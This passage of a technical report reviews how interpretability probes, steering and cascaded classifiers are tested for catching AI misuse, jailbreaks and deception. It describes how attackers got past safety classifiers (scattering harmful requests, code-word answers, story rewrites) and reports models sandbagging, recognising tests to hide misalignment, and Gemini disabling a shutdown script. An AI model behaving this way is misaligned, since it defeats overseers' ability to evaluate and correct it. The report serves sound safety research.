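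A medical experiment shows what this means for an actual safety problem. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, recognised only 65 of the 144 in its answers. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then tried to correct the answers by steering:

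- A steering vector at strength 1 corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of the 65 the model had caught. A random vector corrected 7.
- At strength 10 the vector corrected 19 and lost 4, which raised the share of hazards caught from 45% to 56%.
- Raising the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards changed no verdicts on the hazardous cases at all.

The team built the vector from the same cases it was trying to correct, so 56% may be optimistic. It also trained the SAE on only these 400 cases, so the last result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. But a clinic that had this model and this probe would clearly do better to use the probe as an alarm than to steer the model.

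The probe's score may partly reflect differences between invented and real messages. Physicians had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real messages would have scored about 0.83. The actual probe did much better, but an operator would want its score on real messages alone, and those include only 12 hazards. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks for this reason, along with the simplest probe that will do the job and repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits.

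People can also claim too much when steering succeeds. A vector that makes a model refuse more often is a working control, but it may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut, so it doesn't prove that the model has a single internal variable for refusal. Operators rarely need that proof, because it is enough to show with a direct comparison that fewer jailbreaks succeed on a given version of the model at a given steering strength.

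Papers often don't word their claims this carefully. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 47% to 54% could be read as stronger than the method supported, depending on how they coded common phrases. In typical cases, a paper reported a probe result as what a model "encodes", or one working circuit (a group of connected components) as "the" circuit. Language models did most of the coding and agreed only moderately about the wording. The percentages describe wording, so they don't mean that half the findings are wrong. Because the wording can overstate the evidence, it helps operators to read the method before the abstract.

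### Comparing proposals for grading evidence

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features at six levels. The lowest is that information is present in the activations, and the highest is that an explanation correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. The levels in between include claims that the method has recovered the model's true directions and that intervening on a feature changes behaviour in the way claimed. The paper does not require researchers to meet the levels in order, so an operator who needs proof that steering works does not also need proof that an SAE found the model's true features.

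*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) grades the realism of the test data instead. It studies monitors for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email. Mock cases, which only show that the software runs, rank lowest. Synthetic cases and replays of recorded tasks rank higher, and the strongest evidence comes from cases where the monitored model itself generates the unsafe action. On 280 cases of that kind, one monitor based on internal activations scored 0.54, barely above guessing. A simple rule that checked the tool call scored a perfect 1.0, but only because it had access to the unsafe call that defined the right answer. A perfect score is always a reason to check what information the detector had and when it had it.

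The grades are independent. Researchers can show convincingly that a feature causes refusals on prompts they made up, and a detector can do well on real attacks even if nobody knows why it works. For most safety uses, realistic data should count for more than explanation, because correctly explaining the results of a test that doesn't resemble the service doesn't make users safer. Explanation becomes important when realistic tests are impossible, as they often are for behaviour that a model would hide.

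In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on who applies an evidence scale than on the scale itself. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because they had used different methods. To catch such conflicts, Lan and colleagues call for continuous public review, from which guidelines could develop. One precedent they cite is GRADE, a system doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. The initial checks they propose are simple: running the method on a random baseline, testing it on random samples as well as favourable examples, and reporting failures. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should rely on an audit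 system until people have tested it in practice. The same caution applies to the tiers below.

### Evidence tiers by consequence

The more harm a mistake can do, the stronger the evidence should be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes a similar principle for responses to detected misuse, which range from flagging a conversation for review to ending a session or contacting the police. Its guidance describes current practice and doesn't set pass marks. The tiers below are this report's own synthesis of the research above and the comparison with medicine, and no laboratory or regulator has adopted them.

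| Use of the tool | What a mistake does | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Staff draw wrong conclusions from the logs | Better than chance on recent traffic from the exact model version, with people checking a sample of flagged and unflagged prompts |
| Triggering a second check | Missed attacks never reach the second check; false alarms waste its time | Recall on realistic attacks absent from training; false positive rate on ordinary traffic; a test of both checks together |
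| Blocking automatically | Harmless users get a refusal that nobody reviews | Everything required for a second check, plus false positive rates by language and type of user, attacks by people who know the tool, and better results than a simpler filter |
| Altering every reply | All users may get worse answers without knowing it | Comparison of steered and unsteered copies at the exact strength; a random vector as a control; a broad search for side effects; informed attacks; better results than a prompt or fine-tuning |
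| Supporting a release decision | A dangerous model goes out with too few precautions | Success at finding planted problems in blind tests; separate evidence from behaviour; a case for release that would stand without the tool's all-clear |

Logging needs the least evidence because nobody acts on a single flag, although the operator still has to protect users' privacy. It is also the cheapest way to collect the realistic data that every other use requires. The risk is that staff start to rely on the logs. If a team cancels its weekly manual review because the probe has raised few flags, the probe has replaced the review and needs enough evidence to justify that. The operator should choose the tier based on what people will stop doing once the tool is running.

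A two-stage system misses an attack if either stage misses it. If a probe flags 90% of attacks for a larger model, and the larger model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The larger model might have caught 90% by reading everything, so adding the probe saves money but loses some safety. That can be a sensible trade, but the operator will see the loss only by testing both stages together. The Forum's guidance recommends testing safeguards separately, to find weak parts, and in combination, to find failures that appear only when they interact. It also notes that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have.

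Blocking and steering are harder to rank. Blocking affects the user more because they get no answer, but they know they didn't get one. Steering is higher in the table mainly because its errors are harder to see. Severity can override this order. A block that is the only safeguard keeping instructions for a biological weapon from the public needs stronger evidence than a steering vector that makes replies more polite.

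When deciding whether to release a model, a developer can reasonably act on fairly weak internal evidence of a problem, but needs strong evidence before concluding that the model is safe because a tool found nothing wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case where a tool made a developer less confident. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of its existing tests, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. If that finding had been an artefact of the steering, it would have led to some unnecessary investigation, but a mistaken all-clear could do far more harm.

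Even strong evidence may not be enough on its own to justify declaring a model safe. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one contributor asks how anyone would know they hadn't missed the deceptive mechanism. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives internal evidence a minor or moderate role in convincing other people that a model is misaligned, mainly by helping them interpret something the model visibly did. Blind tests offer partial reassurance. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and measure how often colleagues who don't know the goal find it, but problems that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

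### How strict the bar should be

Google DeepMind's team argues for judging tools by results on proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it would have progressed faster with such tasks than with reconstruction scores. It also recommends trying the simplest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team was able to investigate without a probe by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. After the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

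The tiers follow this approach by including outcome tests and comparisons with simpler tools. The team warns that people can optimise too hard for a proxy, which is the same problem that surrogate measures have. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Critics object that the pragmatic approach only shifts the work of understanding a model to validation. Measuring recall requires knowing which test cases are truly positive. People can usually identify a jailbreak by reading the conversation, but to identify deception they may need to know what the model was computing, which is what they wanted to learn from the tool. The objection is therefore weak against a misuse detector at any tier, or against steering whose effects show up in the text. It is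 a serious problem for a developer that wants to cite a deception probe in a release decision, because a larger test set wouldn't solve it.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that success on a proxy supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations under which the tool would pass the proxy but fail at the real task. They cite the SAE probes that failed when the data changed. Wider testing partly addresses this problem and may be enough for logging or a second check. It is less adequate for automatic blocks, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. Knowing why a tool works would help the operator guess where it will fail. But CAST showed that a convincing mechanism can still lead to a harmful treatment, so this knowledge is better used to choose the tests than to replace them.

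*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that metrics crowd out understanding because researchers who do the extra work of studying a model's internals are judged against simpler methods that don't require it. This is a fair worry about which research survives, though it doesn't justify an operator choosing the worse tool. It is also a reason for developers not to present a tool that merely improved a metric as evidence that they understand their model.

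Others defend imperfect tools because they reduce risk at the margin. One commenter on the DeepMind essay doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks incremental measures could still reduce risk a great deal. Combining measures can help a lot when their failures are unrelated. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss only 1%. But if the same attacks get past both, they still miss 10%, and the second filter only adds false positives.

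Some added layers of protection do harm. In the medical experiment, Basu and colleagues also steered a second model, built to route its computation through readable medical concepts. Their best steering intervention on this model corrected 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Altering random concepts did about as well. The marginal argument is therefore sound for a log or an extra check that leaves existing safeguards in place, but an operator can't assume that steering will do no harm.

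Delay has a downside too, since existing weaknesses remain during testing. The tiers reduce this problem because an operator can start before it has all the evidence. It can log traffic within days, use the logs to test a second check, and move on to automatic blocking if the results hold up. If a new jailbreak is already spreading, the operator could reasonably block it with only the evidence required for a second check, provided it sets an end date for the block and collects the missing evidence in the meantime. This exception doesn't apply to release decisions, because holding back a new model costs money and postpones its benefits but doesn't allow an attack to continue.

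## Testing a probe that watches for misuse

A probe for misuse is easier to test than one for deception, because people can usually check its verdicts by reading the conversation.

Three AI developers published tests of misuse probes in 2026. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for detecting cyber misuse of Beam, a Reflection AI model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a probe to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

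### Labelling the data

Someone first has to decide which conversations count as misuse. Google's team had cybersecurity experts label short prompts. The harmless examples included requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The team suspects that some of its probes' apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, so an operator should reread a sample of these errors before trusting an error rate.

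Reflection AI used about a million labels for training, far more than experts could write by hand. The data were sessions in which a model worked as an agent over many steps. One language model divided each session into chunks of one request, action or explanation each. A language-model judge then answered a fixed series of policy questions about every chunk, and left the chunk unlabelled if its answers led to conflicting verdicts.

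The unit that people label should match the action the probe will trigger. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per session or one per chunk, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. Probes trained on session labels scored 0.958 at recognising harmful sessions but only 0.641 at locating the harmful requests inside them. Probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.947 and 0.900 on the same two tasks. An operator that closes harmful sessions could use either kind of label, but one that wants to stop a single harmful answer and let the session continue needs chunk labels.

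The same judge labelled Reflection's training and test data, so a high score partly measures how well the probe learned to imitate the judge. The judge's mistakes can also make the probe look worse than it is. The researchers read chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, from sessions that were harmful elsewhere, and many of these chunks appeared harmful. Human labels on a random sample of the test set would show how large both effects are.

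### Keeping the test data different from the training data

Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, found that academic formatting was accidentally correlated with harmless requests in their synthetic data. They used this correlation to attack their own classifiers by adding requests for academic formatting to harmful prompts. A test set from the same generator would have had the same correlation, so it would not have revealed the problem.

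Kramár and colleagues therefore tested their probes on nine kinds of data, four of which they had kept out of training and validation (the stage at which a team chooses settings such as the threshold). No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. In the table, errors on harmless data are false positives, and errors on attacks are misses. The selected probe is the design the team chose, and the last column gives the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompt.

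| Test data | In training? | In validation? | Linear probe errors | Selected probe errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: short security questions | Yes | No | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless: security conversations of several turns | Yes | No | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Harmless: long coding prompts | No | No | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
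| Attacks: short prompts | Yes | Yes | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks: conversations of several turns | Yes | No | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks: long prompts | No | No | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | No | No | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks: automatic rewrites | No | No | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Even where the table has "yes" in every column, the datasets differed. The ordinary training prompts came from a different Google product than the test prompts, and the test used only coding prompts, while validation used none.

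The team also checked for hidden duplicates. It had made long attacks by inserting short ones into large amounts of code, and 1,711 of the 2,147 long prompts contained a request that matched the short training data. The team removed these prompts because a probe could otherwise have passed the test by recognising requests from its training data. Anthropic's researchers similarly tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training, since one person's jailbreaks tend to resemble each other.

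The worst failure was on long prompts, where the linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks, compared with 13.69% on short prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens, so a long harmless context can hide a short attack. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 form a harmful request and score +5 each, while the rest are harmless code and score −1. The average is (500 − 899,900)/900,000, or about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. Taking the highest token score instead would give +5, but a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm. One of the team's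 designs based on maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

The selected probe combines the two approaches. It takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest average. With equal weights, a run with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4, while a run of ten harmful tokens at +5 averages +5. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

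The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that performed about as well as the selected probe. However, the scores that guided the search were based partly on long prompts, so its results on long prompts are less independent than the others. The same problem arises whenever a team redesigns a probe because it failed a test. The test is then part of development, so the team needs a new one.

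Even a better-designed probe needs realistic training data. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their probe only on synthetic sessions from an automated attacker, and another on a similar-sized mixture of those sessions, deployment data and data from outside vendors. On new deployment and vendor sessions, the mixture raised the score for locating harm from 0.698 to 0.836. On new synthetic sessions, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.937 to 0.930, so an operator that tested only on synthetic data would have chosen the worse probe.

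### Fixing the threshold

The threshold decides how a probe trades missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that gave the lowest weighted error on the validation data, which consisted of ordinary short prompts and short attacks:

weighted error = (50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

In an earlier version, the team gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The change made a large difference to the same probe design:

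| Test data | Errors with weight 1 | Errors with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Attacks: short prompts | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks: automatic rewrites | 69.61% | 42.46% |

These weights express a judgement about harm. Under the final weights, one extra percentage point of false positives is as bad as ten extra points of misses. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, then over a million conversations this treats about 10,000 false alarms as equal to 10 missed attacks, or 1,000 false alarms for each missed attack. Under the earlier weights, the ratio was 200 to one. Neither ratio is right for every service, so an operator should work out its own from the statement of intended use.

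Reflection AI set its thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, counting a session as flagged if any chunk crossed the threshold. That is sensible for agents, because a single false alarm can interrupt hours of legitimate work. The team set thresholds the same way for text monitors, which are language models that read the conversation. One of these used Kimi K3, a large open model.

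| Test result | Reflection's probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, and it is easy to read too much into it. The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, though it also flags more harmless chunks. It is barely better at telling whether a session contains any harm. That lead grows at a stricter setting, with a target of flagging 1% of harmless sessions, where the probe detected 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 64.9%. The comparison can't show that activations contain more useful information than text, because the probe was trained on the judge's labels while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

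The probe can also detect misuse too late. At the 5% setting, its first alarm came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, and another 168 triggered no alarm. A late alarm may be of little use to an operator that wants to stop an agent before it runs a destructive command.

### Harmless traffic and base rates

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without a description of the traffic it was measured on. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of short harmless security questions. It also flagged 11.48% of longer harmless security conversations, but every published rate for that test is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 conversations. If so, a single false alarm changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

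The false-alarm rate of Reflection's probe varied even more at its 5% setting. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, 6.93% of harmless sessions in the deployment data, and 19.30% of those from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The last figure is very uncertain, but the pattern fits the idea that sessions closer to hacking are harder to judge. On single requests, text monitors did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. At the 1% setting, the probe wrongly flagged 2.00% of harmless security requests, compared with 0.13% for Kimi K3, though the probe also caught more of the harmful ones. A service that mostly answers short questions might prefer a text monitor if it can afford one.

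Even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and its probe has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The probe then raises:

- 0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999, or about 10,000, false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is a real attack. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, finding 90 attacks takes about 840 hours. If the service automatically blocks flagged conversations instead, it blocks about 111 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

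For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. If a probe raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless conversations, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the operator would need about 33,000 such conversations without a false alarm to show that the rate is this low. Google's test set of 33,132 ordinary short prompts would have been barely large enough. One text monitor flagged none of Reflection's 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but by the paper's calculation its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million harmless sessions.

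### What a second check changes

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a slower, more accurate model checks what the probe flags. The next table continues the example, and all its rates are assumptions. The second model recognises 90% of the attacks that reach it, and the rows vary how often it wrongly confirms a false alarm and how much the probe passes on.

| Set-up | Attacks caught | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
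|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check confirms 1% of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second check confirms 10% of them | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Looser probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, including 98 attacks; second check confirms 1% of the false alarms | 88 | 550 | 14% |

The third row shows why the operator shouldn't rely on the second model's error rate on ordinary traffic. The only harmless conversations that reach the second model are those the probe wrongly flagged, which are probably harder than average to classify, so the operator has to measure its error rate on those cases. In the last row, a looser threshold at the first stage recovers most of the attacks that the stricter one missed, but the second model has to read about 55,000 conversations instead of 10,000.

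Google's cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above a higher one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything still did better than Flash. The margins of error are wide, though, and the team found the best thresholds by trying many on the test data, so a new test might show a smaller gain.

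Anthropic built its cascade to replace the original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which had one filter for prompts and another for replies, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. Attackers got past the prompt filter by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, and past the reply filter by having the model answer in code words. The new system reads the reply together with the prompt. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and if the score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange too. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar order for monitoring the company's internal traffic, with probes first and a model-based reviewer next.

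Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier reading every exchange. The 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of requests wrongly refused, not a false positive rate, because some of the refusals were presumably correct. An earlier Anthropic cascade without a probe refused slightly less, 0.036%, but used about eight times as much computation.

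Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier complement each other. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this bias is probably small. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a reason to test a cascade on scientists' questions.

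### Attackers who adapt

Google's selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, but it missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Rewriting could have made some attacks harmless, so an automatic grader checked that the model's answers were still harmful. It compared each answer with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

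The attacker was fairly weak. In the main test it wrote each story once, without learning whether the probe had flagged it. The team had also tried letting it revise its prompt after each failure, but this worked no better than repeating the first step. That result may reflect the limits of this automated attacker more than what a skilled person could do with the same feedback. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

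Attackers can also try again. With its best instructions, the automated attacker succeeded on about 26% of single attempts. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 95% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others, but the risk from repeated attempts is still a good reason to count alarms per account as well as per conversation.

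Automated attacks need careful scoring too. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacks, the scoring counted a missing answer as a success, so the search found prompts long enough to crash the server. The team fixed this by counting missing answers as failures.

Reflection AI tested its probe on recorded attacks against Beam by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to its target. Shade had succeeded in 1,282 of its 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. When the researchers replayed the successes with the probe running, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell to 0.56%. The results by type of harmful behaviour are less reassuring. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 behaviours, and on 16 of those 77, at least one success still got past the probe. Shade had also never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to it.

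Anthropic's test comes closest to a real contest between attackers and a defense. Anthropic gave outside testers access to the protected model, so they could learn from its refusals, and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all eight forbidden questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

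This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade before it. Testers found five serious weaknesses in that cascade in 569,000 attempts. At the same rate, they would find about 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. Such a contest can also miss weaknesses. No tester in the earlier cascade's bounty programme found a method that worked on all the questions, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

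Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software surrounding a classifier could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier itself was sound. Testers should therefore attack the complete service as it will be deployed.

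## Testing a probe for deception and other hidden states

Reading a conversation is usually enough to identify misuse, but it helps much less in deciding whether a model believed its own answer, failed a test on purpose (sandbagging), or recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness), because the model can produce the same words either way. For example, "I don't have any information about your gender" is honest from an ordinary model but a lie from one that researchers have trained to assume every user is a woman and to deny doing so.

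A team testing a probe for hidden states therefore has to establish the right answer for each test case indirectly, and every method of doing this can make a poor probe look good.

### Why the labels are uncertain

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

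One reason is that a misleading act can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be no more strategic than the dog. Researchers can test for strategy by changing what the other party seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but they have to do this for each kind of example.

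Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and described its own expression before assuring the President that everything was secure. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but it reads more like fiction, and writing a character who lies is not itself lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it very often named AI research.

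A prompt can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its answer was false but honest, and a dataset that labelled it a lie would be wrong.

Two common remedies help only partly. Researchers can look for knowing falsehoods instead of deception, which removes the need to prove intent, but they still have to show what the model believed. Or they can label an answer a lie when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to lie. A probe that passes this test may only have learned to detect written plans, which a text monitor can already do, whereas a probe is most needed when the model writes no plan down.

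### What AUROC measures and what it hides

Most studies of these probes report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen example of the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen example without it (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*). An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, a deception probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

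Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. But a threshold low enough to catch all three lies would also flag one of the four honest answers.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, includes a probe for falsified reports. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified cases at a 2% false positive rate, and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of their work. The probe could therefore detect only signs of falsification in the text, not information in Gemini's activations that the text didn't reveal.

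Figures at a fixed threshold can mislead too. In the best-known study of deception probes, published in 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Each training pair presented the same true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers tested the probe on other situations, such as a trading bot that conceals insider trading, and reported at least 96% recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%. An error in the threshold doesn't affect AUROC, so nobody could have noticed it from that score.

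The threshold also depends on few examples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe, set it using 1,000 ordinary chats, so a false positive rate of 1% depends on the ten highest-scoring chats.

### Lies on request and clues in the test data

Telling a model to lie is the easiest way to get labelled examples, and the resulting probes do best on tests that resemble their training. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of honest-or-dishonest pairs, and the best probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on new pairs. They also tested the probes on honest and deceptive versions of 27 scenarios (54 examples). The two versions of each scenario differed only in the system prompt, as in training, and the best probe scored 0.992. On 742 role-play examples where the answers themselves differed, the best scored only 0.706,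 so the first two tests alone would have made the probes look nearly perfect when they were not. Apollo's probe had reached 0.964 on the role-play data, so the small size of Llama 3.1 8B may explain part of the drop.

Detectors' accuracy drops just as clearly when the lie comes from training instead of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open models to lie about trivia they knew, and trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive answers a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones.

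Some tests contain clues unrelated to deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. The detector had learned which model wrote the text. It used a numerical summary of the text instead of activations, but a probe could also learn to identify the model instead of deception.

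A probe can depend on a single tag in the prompt. One developer's probe for whether a model believed it was under observation had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length made little difference.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe to tell tests from real use and ran it on four datasets used to study deception. It classified all of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and 81% of the role-play prompts as tests. In some of this data, the deceptive conversations also looked more test-like than the honest ones. A deception probe could therefore score well on such data partly by recognising tests, and it would lose that advantage in real use.

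### Models trained to hide something

A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, named after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Training gives researchers more control than prompting, but it doesn't show what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may now believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

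Cooney and colleagues' own 13 models write out their reasoning before they answer. One translated a sentence into French with feminine endings because "the user is female", then denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Such a contradiction is much better evidence of a lie, but relying on it restricts the test to lies that researchers can detect by other means, and favours detectors that read the reasoning. The detector that did scored 0.82, which Cooney and colleagues attribute partly to how they had checked the models.

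In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, and a second team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. Two of the five sandbagged, underperforming unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not, but two of them had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. After 160 person-hours the auditors had classified one model correctly. They were then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they had classified two correctly.

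The probes gave raised deception scores across many tasks for Cedar, a sandbagger that imitated a weaker model, but the auditors didn't trust the probes and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The auditors had reason for doubt, since the probes also responded to double negatives, a habit the other team had trained into one innocent model and one sandbagger. Evidence without established error rates is hard to act on even when it is right, so a developer has to validate a probe before relying on it in an audit. The game included only five models and one team of auditors, which is too few to establish those error rates.

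Training Cedar on a single correct answer eventually exposed its sandbagging, because its performance then jumped. The same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

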